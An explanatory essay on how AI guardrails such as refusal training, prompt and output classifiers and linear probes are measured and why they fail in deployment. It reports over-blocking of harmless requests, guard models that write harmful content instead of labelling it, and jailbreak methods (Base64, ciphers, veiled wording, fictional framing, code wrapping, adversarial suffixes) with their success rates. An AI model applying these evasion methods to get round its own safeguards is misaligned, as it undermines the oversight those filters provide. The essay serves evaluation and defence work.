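# Why AI Guardrails Fail in Deployment

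## What guardrails are and how their performance is measured

Guardrails are safeguards meant to stop an AI system from producing or assisting with harmful content, such as working malware or instructions for making a nerve agent. In a chatbot built on a large language model (a program that writes text one small piece, or token, at a time), they include training the model to decline harmful requests, using separate classifiers to screen prompts and answers, and monitoring user accounts. Developers test these safeguards before release, and many score well, but they can still miss harmful requests or block harmless ones once real people use the product.

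Some of those people attack the guardrails on purpose. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a system to produce what its guardrails should block. One jailbreak may work on a single request and fail on the next; a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, chemical weapons for instance. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, concentrate on the universal kind, because a novice who wants to make such a weapon needs detailed and correct help with many separate steps and has no way of checking the answers. (Jailbreaks come from the user. In an indirect prompt injection, the hostile instructions sit in material that the system reads, such as a web page or an email, and the user may well be the victim.)

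### One message through the system

When a user types a question into a chatbot, the operator has already placed a system prompt in front of it, a block of standing instructions that users do not normally see. A system prompt changes what the model is likely to write, but it cannot block anything. Its effect is large enough to measure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests, both in single messages and in longer conversations.

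An input classifier scores the prompt before the main model starts its answer, and can end the exchange at that point. It is a separate model, often a smaller one, that only sorts harmful text from harmless text. Its only input is the prompt. Classifiers can also be used to steer the answer away from harm instead of blocking it. For example, Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes adding instructions to the system prompt when a classifier detects signs of spam or malware. The company stops the reply altogether only in a narrow set of cases.

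The question now reaches the main model, which is trained to refuse harmful requests. The model receives the whole conversation as input, and besides accepting or declining a request, it can answer only the safe part or point a distressed user towards help. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, therefore has to grade more than refusals. The main metric in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the share of responses and actions that don't violate its safety policies. OpenAI ran these tests and its jailbreak tests without the surrounding production safeguards, so the scores apply to the model alone, not the whole product.

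While the answer streams to the user, another classifier scores it. This can be an output classifier, which scores only the answer, or an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with its prompt. In the design Sharma and colleagues describe, the output classifier gives a new score at every token, and the system cuts the answer off as soon as one score passes a set limit.

Scoring every token of every answer with a second language model takes a lot of computation. A linear probe takes much less. It is a simple classifier whose input is the main model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes anyway) instead of the text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against roughly 8 billion for a small external classifier. The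 paper's system runs a probe on all traffic and escalates the suspicious part, about 5.5%, to a stronger classifier. The whole system refused 0.05% of queries, so only about one in 110 escalated exchanges ended in a block.

The last layer reviews conversations after they end. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and then looks for misuse across each account's summaries, because some misuse, such as an automated influence operation, may look innocent message by message. It issues warnings and, in severe cases, terminates accounts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists a similar layer called offline detection and threat disruption. OpenAI also feeds risk assessments back into the live system, so that the model refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts rated as higher risk. This kind of review comes too late to prevent the first harmful answer, but it can prevent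 later ones.

### From text to a score, and from a score to a decision

A classifier turns text into a number. Developers train it on many exchanges that carry a label, harmful or harmless, and adjust its internal weights until the harmful ones tend to get high numbers. The linear probe is the simplest case:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

Here *x* is the list of activations, *w* a list of learned weights and *b* a learned constant. The sum inside the brackets, the logit, can take any value, and the sigmoid function σ converts it to a score between 0 and 1. This score is not necessarily the probability that an exchange is harmful, because training sets contain a far higher proportion of harmful examples than real traffic does. A score of 0.9 need not mean that nine in ten such exchanges are harmful.

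The threshold is the score above which the system blocks or escalates an exchange. If the threshold is 0.8, an exchange that scores 0.79 goes through. When two classifiers look at the same exchange, the system needs a rule for combining their scores. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the probe's logit by 0.55 and the stronger classifier's logit by 0.45, then add the two. In an invented example, the probe gives 2.0, which strongly indicates harm, and the stronger classifier gives −3.0. The sum is −0.25, which the sigmoid turns into 0.44, so the exchange passes if the threshold is 0.5.

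Scoring is harder when the answer is streamed. Each training label applies to a whole exchange, but the system has to act on a partial answer, and a single odd token with a high score could end a harmless reply. To prevent this, Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's logits over 16 tokens during training and keep a running average in deployment, so that only sustained evidence of harm triggers the filter.

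The right threshold for a classifier depends on which errors its developers are willing to accept. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks while staying under fixed limits on false alarms. One limit allowed at most an extra 0.5% of wrong flags on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. An earlier prototype prioritized robustness, and its classifiers and thresholds were strict enough to refuse about 44% of the traffic on claude.ai. That made it unusable as a product, though it was still useful for research.

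### The metrics

Suppose a test set holds 100 harmful and 900 harmless exchanges, and a filter flags 90 of the harmful ones and 9 of the harmless ones. The detection rate is the share of harmful exchanges that the filter catches, 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it wrongly flags, 9 out of 900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful, 90 out of 99, or about 91%.

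Unlike the other measures, precision depends on the mix of harmful and harmless traffic. If another 9,000 harmless exchanges were added to the test set, the filter's precision would drop to about 48%, even with the same detection rate and false positive rate.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", summarizes a classifier's performance across all possible thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful exchange scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so a classifier with an AUC of 0.99 ranks 99 in 100 such pairs correctly. A classifier with a high AUC can still be useless at the threshold an operator needs. For example, a filter that scores 1% of harmless exchanges above every harmful exchange, and ranks everything else perfectly, has an AUC of 0.99. But if the operator can tolerate false alarms on only 0.05% of harmless traffic, the threshold must be higher than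 every harmful exchange's score, and the filter catches nothing.

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked requests, that yield harmful content. The two rates can differ greatly. If a tester tries 20 jailbreaks on each of 10 harmful requests and five attempts succeed, each on a different request, the attack success rate is 2.5% per attempt and 50% per request.

Even with the unit fixed, the attack success rate depends on which attacks the testers count. Sharma and colleagues report two per-attempt rates for Claude models that had refusal training but no classifiers. The rate was about 14% on a sample of prompts from their red-teaming programme, in which outside testers attacked the system for bounties, and 86% on a separate set of machine-generated jailbreaks. Even against a model with no refusal training, the red-teaming sample succeeded only about 16% of the time,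 probably because the testers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers. For the machine-generated set, the team kept only prompts that had succeeded against an unprotected model. The model versions and grading rules also differed, but both rates describe much the same layer of defence, which I suspect nobody would guess from the percentages alone. Adding input and output classifiers reduced the rates to 0.5% on the red-teaming sample and below 5% on the machine-generated set.

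Measured performance also depends on what counts as harmful content. In the red-teaming sample, an answer counted as harmful if it matched at least half of the detail that an unguarded model gave. Long answers could gain points through length alone, and Sharma and colleagues think many high-scoring answers were much less useful to an attacker than their scores implied.

### Why the harmless majority limits a filter

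Nearly all chatbot use is harmless, which strongly affects how a filter performs in practice. A hypothetical service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter catches 90% of the harmful ones. The table compares two false positive rates.

| Per day, invented service | 0.05% of harmless traffic flagged | 0.38% of harmless traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges caught | 90 | 90 |
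| Harmful exchanges missed | 10 | 10 |
| Harmless exchanges flagged | about 5,000 | about 38,000 |
| Precision | about 1.8% | about 0.24% |
| False flags for each harmful exchange caught | about 56 | about 422 |

In general, if *h* is the share of exchanges that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{hd}{hd + (1-h)f}$$

With *h* at one in 100,000, false positives far outnumber correct flags. Catching all 100 harmful exchanges would raise precision only from 1.8% to just under 2%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0009%, or one harmless exchange in 110,000. At 1.8% precision, a company that banned accounts after a single flag would be wrong about 98 times in 100, which is a good reason to escalate first and look for patterns across an account.

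The two published flag rates both come from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, but they measure different things. The 0.38% is a rise in refusals across 5,000 sampled conversations, or about 19 conversations, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* announcement describes it as not statistically significant. The 0.05% is the share of queries that the newer system would have refused during a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the filter ran on live traffic and engineers recorded its decisions without acting on them. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design, its rate was 0.073%. The 0.38% and 0.05% figures include correct refusals, but so little traffic is harmful that they are a fair approximation of the false positive rate.

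An average false-positive rate also hides which users are affected. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in false positives on chemistry questions than on traffic in general. If all 5,000 false flags in the invented service fell on the 1% of exchanges that concern chemistry or biology, the filter would block one in 20 of those exchanges. Students and laboratory staff would find the product close to unusable for some of their work, while other users would hardly notice.

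The large number of harmless exchanges limits how strict a filter can be. Lowering the threshold might catch a few of the 10 missed exchanges, but it would also interrupt thousands more harmless ones. A filter as strict as the 44% prototype would stop about 4.4 million exchanges a day.

### Misses, evasions and over-blocking

A harmful exchange can get past a guardrail because the user deliberately evades it, as in a jailbreak, or without any attempt at evasion. A user may plainly ask for something harmful and get an answer, or the danger may emerge gradually over a conversation. OpenAI, for example, tests its models on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. A test made up of clever attacks is a poor measure of how the system responds to users who aren't trying to evade the guardrail.

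Over-blocking is the opposite error, in which a guardrail stops a harmless exchange. *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, a June 2026 article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reported that the question "What is protein?" had triggered Claude Fable 5's safeguards. Some over-blocking is deliberate. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters, knowing that they would block some benign work. It uses the term "false positive" only for blocked uses that a classifier was not intended to block. A programmer whose legitimate task falls within the margin still gets no answer, whether or not Anthropic counts the block as an error.

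One of these failures can become rarer from one model to the next while another becomes more common. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics, yet gave undesirable responses to plain, single-message harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. A combined accuracy figure could have hidden this difference. OpenAI also reports difficult ordinary requests, jailbreaks and over-refusal separately for GPT-6 Astra. It warns that the error rates on its difficult requests do not represent average production traffic, because it built that test around cases that earlier models had handled badly.

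A repair will also probably last longer for ordinary misses than for evasions. Lowering the threshold may reduce both at first, but a blocked attacker can change the prompt and try again, while someone who asked plainly will probably keep asking in much the same way.

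## When real traffic differs from the training data

A safety filter often makes mistakes even when no one is attacking it, because the text it receives in use differs from the text its developers trained and tested it on. Researchers call this distribution shift. Any classifier loses some accuracy on new material, but safety filters often lose far more than their test scores suggest, perhaps partly because of how developers assemble the training data.

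### Shortcuts

Developers usually combine several datasets because no single source has plenty of both harmful and harmless labelled text. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 1,000 harmless office emails and 1,000 jailbreaks, and nearly all the jailbreaks are long role-playing scripts. The classifier might learn to recognise attacks, or it might learn that text with a greeting and a signature is harmless and text with an invented character is harmful, which is easier and works almost as well on this data. A shortcut is a feature that indicates which dataset an example came from instead of whether the example is harmful.

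This shortcut makes the guardrail miss attacks and block harmless requests. It passes an email with hostile instructions hidden in the middle because the email still has its greeting and signature, and it blocks a novelist who wants help with a character.

The usual test won't reveal the problem. The developer shuffles all 2,000 examples, trains on 80% and tests on the rest. But the 200 or so emails in the test portion also have greetings and signatures, and the jailbreaks there also have characters, so a classifier that learned only the shortcut scores close to 100%. Five-fold cross-validation, which repeats the test with a different fifth held back each time, doesn't help because every fifth comes from the same two collections.

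### Leaving out a whole dataset

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much the usual test overstates a filter's performance. The study combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, indirect prompt injections, attempts to extract a secret password, and harmless material such as emails from the energy company Enron. Eleven of the datasets, which hold about 61% of the prompts, are each entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so knowing which of them a prompt came from is enough to know its label.

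Fomin trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and tested them by leaving out one dataset at a time:

1. Set one dataset aside, say the Enron emails.
2. Train a new probe on all the other datasets.
3. Score every Enron email with that probe and keep the scores.
4. Put the Enron emails back, set the next dataset aside and train again from scratch. Continue until every dataset has had its turn. (This took 17 rounds, because Fomin merged two password datasets that shared a system prompt.)
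5. Calculate the accuracy on each dataset separately, then pool all the scores into one AUC.

The probe's AUC was 0.996 under five-fold cross-validation and 0.912 on datasets excluded from its training. This 8.4-point drop means that the share of harmful-harmless pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%, a 22-fold increase. The drop was 8.0 points for probes on the larger Gemma-3-27B and about 15 to 17 points for two small Qwen models. Probes on all four models had nearly perfect AUCs under cross-validation.

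Six of the datasets have an official test set, which allows a direct comparison. The two accuracy figures for each dataset are based on somewhat different samples.

| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy, same source in training | Accuracy, dataset left out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap | Password extraction | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
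| qualifire | Jailbreaks and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| enron | Harmless business email | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | Injections and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | Injections and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The Enron emails are all harmless, so their row shows the false positive rate, which rose from 0.8% to 17.4% when the probe's training data included no Enron emails. Probes also missed harmful inputs in other datasets. The probe caught 91% of the plain harmful requests in AdvBench but only 43% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. On InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in the output of software tools, the Llama probe caught 99% and the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none. Nobody could have predicted these results from the cross-validation scores, which were above 0.99.

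Fomin also tried three ready-made alternatives on indirect prompt injection. Meta's PromptGuard 2 caught 37% of the attacks, Meta's LlamaGuard caught 27%, and an ordinary Llama model instructed to act as a judge caught 7%. LlamaGuard caught 97% of direct harmful requests, which Meta trained it to detect. Fomin could not run either of Meta's filters on the InjecAgent test because their input format has no place for tool descriptions.

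Fomin's probe caught 67% of the indirect attacks, but it also flagged harmless prompts more often than the other detectors did. With false positive rates matched, it caught 60% of the attacks, compared with 27% for LlamaGuard, and 65%, compared with 7% for the judge. At a threshold strict enough to match PromptGuard 2's 0.4% false positive rate, it caught 21%, compared with 37% for PromptGuard 2.

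### Do shortcuts explain the gap?

The shortcuts were certainly available. Fomin trained a separate classifier to name the dataset that a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, against 5.6% for guessing. To find individual shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a model's activations as a very long list of features, few of them active at once, each ideally corresponding to one recognizable concept. The test is whether a feature keeps its weight when a dataset disappears:

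$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of feature *j* in a classifier trained on all the datasets, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight in a classifier trained without dataset *i*. The retention score $r_j$ uses the removal that shrinks the feature's weight the most. One feature that was active far more often on malicious prompts kept only 3% of its weight when the jayavibhav dataset was removed. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) kept less than half. That share depends on the cutoff, and other reasonable cutoffs give between 14% and 56%.

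When Fomin deleted those 14 features, however, the average AUC changed by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. In another experiment, Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the datasets. Average accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, though it rose 21 points on one set of email attacks and fell 34 on InjecAgent. The information that identifies a dataset seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack, so removing one damages the other. Fomin tried seven standard remedies in all, and the best recovered 0.7 points.

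*False Sense of Security* (2025) gives more direct evidence that probes learn superficial patterns. Its probes were over 98% accurate on familiar data and 15 to 99 points worse on unfamiliar data. They had learned to detect trigger words and the phrasing typical of instructions. Simple methods based on short runs of words performed comparably, which suggests that the probes had not learned a deeper representation of harm.

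Leaving a dataset out of training still imitates deployment imperfectly, because similar datasets may remain in the training data. When Fomin removed AdvBench and HarmBench together, instead of one at a time, accuracy on them fell from 71% to 45%. A new kind of harmful request may not resemble anything in the training data. The test also uses fixed attacks, so it can't measure what happens when an attacker responds to the filter.

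The mix of prompts is unrealistic too. Even at a strict threshold of 0.9, the probe flagged 3.7% of harmless prompts. That would mean about 370,000 false flags a day on the invented service with 10 million exchanges, but the real number would depend on what people type. At the default threshold, the rate was 17.4% on Enron email but only 0.4% on a set of everyday questions and instructions, so the same filter could flag far more harmless prompts in an email assistant than in a homework helper. A filter can look better or worse on held-out datasets than it would on live traffic, and only a trial on live traffic, such as a shadow deployment, can show which.

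### Ten filters and 145 new prompts

Fomin chose the probes' training data, but people who download a finished filter rarely know what data it was trained on. Young (2025) tested ten such filters, which their developers usually call guard models, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. The study used 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones, many of which put a request in a professional setting, such as a security audit or a research project. Young gives separate accuracy figures for nine of the ten filters.

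| Guard model | Public prompts | New prompts | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B (IBM) | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B (Meta) | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B (Meta) | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 |
| ShieldGemma-9B (Google) | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B (IBM) | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 |
| ShieldGemma-2B (Google) | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B (Nvidia) | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 |
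| WildGuard-7B (Allen AI) | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B (Alibaba) | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 |

Some of these drops are misleading. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones, so a guard that lets most prompts through scores higher on the public set even if it is no better at catching harmful prompts there. Young's totals imply that LlamaGuard-3-8B caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and about 20% of the harmful new ones, so nearly all of its 26-point drop comes from the smaller share of harmless prompts in the new set. By the same calculation, Qwen3Guard did get much worse at catching harmful prompts, falling from about 91% to about 30%.

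Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B generalized best, meaning its accuracy dropped least on new prompts, but it was still wrong on half of them and flagged about a third of the harmless ones. The size of the drop means little without the starting accuracy, since a guard that guessed at random would show no drop. This is a problem for Young's argument that generalization should be the main measure of a guard, ahead of overall accuracy.

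There are only 145 new prompts, so each figure has a margin of error of about 8 points. The prompts include a customer's plea for a late refund after a death in the family and a question about which household chemicals never to mix. Young's error counts treat nearly all prompts in the categories these examples come from as ones to refuse, but a guard that allows them may be following its developer's rules.

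Guard models are language models with their own instructions on how to classify a prompt. Young tested five of the guards with seven versions of these instructions. Accuracy varied by 1.0 point for Qwen3Guard, 1.2 for Granite-Guardian-3.3, 3.3 for LlamaGuard-3-1B and 6.8 for Nemotron. ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy varied by 20.7 points, from 48.6% to 69.3%, and was highest with instructions written for a different guard. Qwen3Guard was the most stable of the five but also had the largest drop on new prompts, so the results don't really support Young's suggestion that stability may be a sign of good generalization.

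Two guards sometimes answered the prompt instead of labelling it. Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. Some of the answers were harmful, including a finished disinformation article and scripts for manipulating people. Young found these cases with an automatic search for long, conversational output and checked only a sample by hand. The guards probably do this because they are retrained chat models, and some prompts bring back the old behaviour. A product that uses only the guard's label wouldn't show these answers to anyone, but it would need a rule for handling missing labels.

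### Benchmark contamination

Public test prompts circulate online for years, and developers gather training data from the same internet. If a guard's training set contains a benchmark's prompts, the guard can score well by memorizing them. Young offers this problem, called benchmark contamination, as one possible explanation for the drops, but stresses that the study can't prove it. The new prompts might instead be harder or differ in style from anything in training. Fomin's results show that a large drop can occur without contamination, since accuracy fell by up to 25 points even though an audit found no malicious prompts duplicated between datasets.

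The most direct check for contamination is to search the training data for the test prompts, which usually only the developer can do. An outsider could write new prompts in the same blunt style as the public ones. A guard that had memorized the benchmark should do worse on the new prompts, while one that struggles only with professional settings should do about equally well on both sets. An outsider could also compare prompts by date, because a guard can't have memorized prompts written after its training ended. If its score fell sharply on prompts written after that date, with style and difficulty held constant, contamination would be the likely cause. Young's new prompts differed from the public ones in both novelty and style, so they can't separate the effects of the two.

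### From Reddit posts to chatbot logs

*Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails* (Zhang and Ren, 2025) describes a self-harm filter developed at IBM and trained and tested on 40,000 Reddit posts. The self-harm examples came from a forum called SuicideWatch and the harmless ones from a forum for teenagers, so each post's forum determined its label. On posts held back from training, the filter caught 96% of the self-harm examples with a false positive rate of 1.8%, and 98% of its flags were correct.

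The team then ran the filter on 20,000 logged prompts and answers from language models used inside the company, and precision dropped to 30%. On a smaller set of user-submitted material, precision was between 0% and 13%. Zhang and Ren judged it almost unusable because of false refusals.

Yet the false positive rate on the logs was lower than on Reddit, at 0.37%. About half of the Reddit posts were self-harm examples, but the published percentages imply that only 89 of the 20,000 logged items were. With the same error rates as on Reddit, precision on the logs would have been about 20%, so distribution shift isn't needed to explain the false refusals. But the smaller proportion of harmful text can't by itself explain why the detection rate fell from 96% to 36%.

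Zhang and Ren had two hypotheses. One was that machine-written text differs from human text even when it means the same thing. To test this, they had a small language model paraphrase the Reddit test posts and ran the filter again. It now caught 70% of the self-harm posts instead of 96%, while the false positive rate barely moved. By an automatic measure of similarity, more than 98% of the paraphrases stayed close to the original in meaning. That measure may be too generous, since one of the printed examples had lost several sentences. (Deliberate rewording by attackers is a separate problem.)

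They also hypothesized that people use chatbots for far more topics than appear on two Reddit forums. To address this, they ran the original filter on the logs, had people check what it flagged, and collected the false alarms. After removing duplicates and checking for variety, they added these to the training data as a third class, "neutral", alongside self-harm and the ordinary teenage posts. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

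| 20,000 logged items | Original filter | Retrained filter |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm items caught | 32 | 83 |
| Self-harm items missed | 57 | 6 |
| Harmless items flagged | 74 | 18 |
| Precision | 30% | 82% |
| Detection rate | 36% | 93% |

This is a big improvement, but the new training examples came from the same logs as the test, so the test has the same weakness as a random split. On the user-submitted material, which supplied no training data, the retrained filter caught every self-harm question, but about 70% of its flags on questions were still wrong. Both test sets also leave out anything that five annotators disagreed on, and live traffic includes those cases. Other developers have also decided that this job needs its own training data. ROOST's *Mila’s Suicide Prevention Guardrail* describes a small filter made specifically for suicide-related language in AI answers because general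 filters aren't always well suited to it.

### Other languages and specialist fields

Most developers train and test their filters mainly in English. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, reports that every family of guard models scored highest in English and describes English results as a "deceptive ceiling". *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compares two guards with human judgements on 50 harmful prompts per language. One guard agreed with the annotators on every Korean example but on only 70% of the Swahili ones, and the other agreed on 88% and 64%. The annotators read all the answers in Korean translation, so translation errors could have caused some of the Swahili disagreements.

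The gap between English and other languages may be smaller for the main models' own refusals than for separate filters. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that protections in other languages tended to be only slightly weaker than in English, and that resistance to jailbreaks was the weakest area. An average for a whole language can still hide serious failures. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) proposes that some failures are specific to a particular prompt in a particular language. If so, a filter could handle most Swahili requests well but consistently miss a few that it catches in English.

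Dialects and mixed-language text have received less attention. Developers have trained one multilingual guard on 1.91 million samples in 17 languages, but *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) points out that such projects don't directly study regional Bangla, Bangla mixed with English, or Bangla typed in the Latin alphabet. A good score in standard Bangla may not carry over to these forms.

Small changes within English seem to matter much less, at least for some filters. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026), paraphrasing the instructions changed the guards' verdicts at most 1.4 percentage points more often than a placebo condition did. Detection rates hardly changed, although polite, wordy phrasing lowered one guard's false positive rate by 4.8 points and raised another's by 3.0. Paraphrasing lowered the detection rate of Zhang and Ren's filter by 26 points, but that filter was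 a much smaller model trained on data from two forums.

Specialist English differs more from the training data than a paraphrase does, because the vocabulary is new as well as the wording. *ExpGuard*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, argues that general-purpose guards leave systems exposed in finance, medicine and law, where a harmful request may consist almost entirely of technical terms. Its remedy is again new training data, this time from those three fields.

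## Rewording and encoding

An attacker can create a distribution shift by changing the form of a harmful request while keeping its meaning. The main model may still interpret the request correctly even though the filter no longer detects it. The model's refusal training may also fail to carry over to the new form.

### Why form matters

A filter is usually much smaller than the model it protects, because it has to run on every exchange. Larger models can generally read more kinds of text, so the main model can understand some forms of text that the filter can't. One example is Base64, a standard way of writing any data as letters, digits and a few symbols, which email programs use for attachments. A request in Base64 contains none of the words that a filter has learned to associate with harm.

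Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave an early demonstration of this mismatch in *Jailbroken*, which tested 30 kinds of prompt on 32 harmful requests. GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to one request in plain English, to three when only the request was in Base64, and to 11 when both the request and the answer were. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo gave only one harmful answer in Base64, but this didn't make it safer. In 29 of the 32 cases it neither refused nor answered the question, apparently because it couldn't read the text. A filter with GPT-3.5's abilities would have had little chance of flagging Base64 requests that GPT-4 could answer.

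GPT-4 could read both versions but refused far more of the plain ones, so ability isn't the whole explanation. Wei and colleagues call the second cause mismatched generalization. A model learns to read from an enormous variety of text, but its developers teach it to refuse with fewer and less varied examples. As a result, it can follow instructions in forms for which it has seen few or no refusals. The same can happen to a filter, so a bigger filter may be able to read an encoded request and still not flag it.

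The same study found that combining methods made them much more effective. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 7 to 11 requests under each of three simple methods, but to 30 under the most effective combination. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) hypothesizes that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed together.

### What a disguise costs

Typos and altered characters break a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens, so the filter can no longer detect the words it relies on. These changes do little to hurt the attacker's results, because large models handle bad spelling well. When Wei and colleagues removed the vowels from requests, GPT-4's reply was unclear in only one of 32 cases.

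Attackers can paraphrase or veil a request by replacing the revealing words with euphemisms or metaphors, so the filter has to infer what they mean. But a vague question often gets a vague answer or an answer to a different question, as probably happened in Anthropic's red-teaming sample.

Translation removes the English wording that the filter detects best, and the previous section showed how much this can weaken the filter. But an attacker who doesn't speak the language has to translate the answer back and can't easily spot mistakes in it. The main model may also give less informed answers in that language.

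Ciphers and encodings can leave the filter with no readable words, but they are also the least reliable for the attacker. With a simple letter-substitution cipher, GPT-4 gave five harmful answers and 20 unclear ones, and Claude v1.3 gave one harmful answer and 29 unclear ones. Both models date from 2023, and Wei and colleagues expected later models to decode more, so ciphers have probably become more reliable for attackers.

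A harmful request rewritten as fiction or verse may keep some of its harmful vocabulary but lose its direct, instructional tone. The text looks like creative writing, most of which is harmless. The attacker may get back a story or poem with the technical details missing or made up.

### Fifteen filters under attack

*On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2025) measured how much these changes affect filters. It tested 13 guard models and two versions of an ordinary Mistral model instructed to act as a guard, using 100 plainly harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones.

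The researchers made four kinds of change, which they call mutations: typos in keywords, disguised keywords (for example, with letters removed or swapped for look-alikes), ciphers, and veiled wording. They also tried four kinds of attack from earlier research: jailbreak templates from online forums, nested fictional scenes, coding tasks with a scrambled request inside, and short meaningless suffixes found by automated search.

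The table shows the share of harmful prompts that the filters missed. When a change had several versions, a prompt counts as missed if any version got through. The averages are calculated from the published results for each filter.

| Change to the prompt | Versions | Average of 15 filters | Llama Guard 3 8B | Granite Guardian 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Typos | 5 | 31% | 20% | 2% |
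| Disguised keywords | 6 | 42% | 32% | 2% |
| Veiled wording | 1 | 30% | 32% | 7% |
| Ciphers | 3 | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Jailbreak templates | 84 | 61% | 100% | 2% |
| Fictional scenes | 5 | 39% | 15% | 0% |
| Fictional scenes, reworded template | 5 | 82% | 68% | 29% |
| Coding tasks | 8 | 92% | 87% | 74% |
| One-token suffix | searched | 45% | 54% | 32% |
| Four-token suffix | searched | 96% | 100% | 97% |

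Four-token suffixes were the most effective, followed by ciphers and coding tasks. But some attacks demand more of the attacker than others. The jailbreak templates got 84 attempts per prompt, and a single template got past the filters only about 13% of the time on average. Veiled wording got one attempt and still succeeded 30% of the time, so it is more worrying than its rank in the table suggests. The suffix search also used the filter's internal calculations, which an attacker can get from a downloaded filter but not from one that a company keeps private.

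IBM's Granite Guardian models detect far more harmful prompts with typos and disguised keywords than other filters do, but they also flag many harmless prompts altered in the same ways. The four Granite models flagged 1% to 3% of harmless prompts in their original form. When Bassani and Sanchez replaced one letter in each keyword with one from a neighbouring key, the rate rose to between 19% and 62%, while no other filter went above 3%. With look-alike characters, the Granite models flagged at least 92% of harmless prompts. They seem to have learned to treat odd spelling itself as a sign of harm, which would make them more likely to flag harmless prompts from people who type badly or write in a second language.

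On one of the ciphers, the smallest Granite Guardian 3 model flagged every prompt, harmful or harmless, and the 8B version flagged none. Their detection rates were 100% and 0%, but neither model's verdicts carried any information about what the prompts meant. A test without harmless controls would have ranked the smaller model first. Bassani and Sanchez report no harmless controls for veiled wording, so Granite's good result there could reflect either understanding or a tendency to flag unusual text.

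Some filters were probably trained on particular attacks. The smallest Granite Guardian 3 model caught every prompt placed in the original fictional scenes, but missed up to 98% after Bassani and Sanchez reworded the template without changing its logic.

The study didn't pass the prompts on to a main model, so a miss doesn't mean that the main model would have given a harmful answer. It might also have failed to decode a heavily scrambled request. All the prompts were in English, and the filters had fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Bassani and Sanchez also warn against reading much into the good results, because the harmful prompts were blunt.

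A smaller test by another group had similar results. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) worked with a toll-road company whose customer assistant was based on a language model. Before designing their own filter, they rewrote each of 100 harmful prompts in three ways. An 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard caught 72% of the plain prompts, 50% of those inside a template, 20% inside code and 12% in Base64. With 100 prompts in each set, the differences are too big to be chance, but the test included no harmless prompts for comparison.

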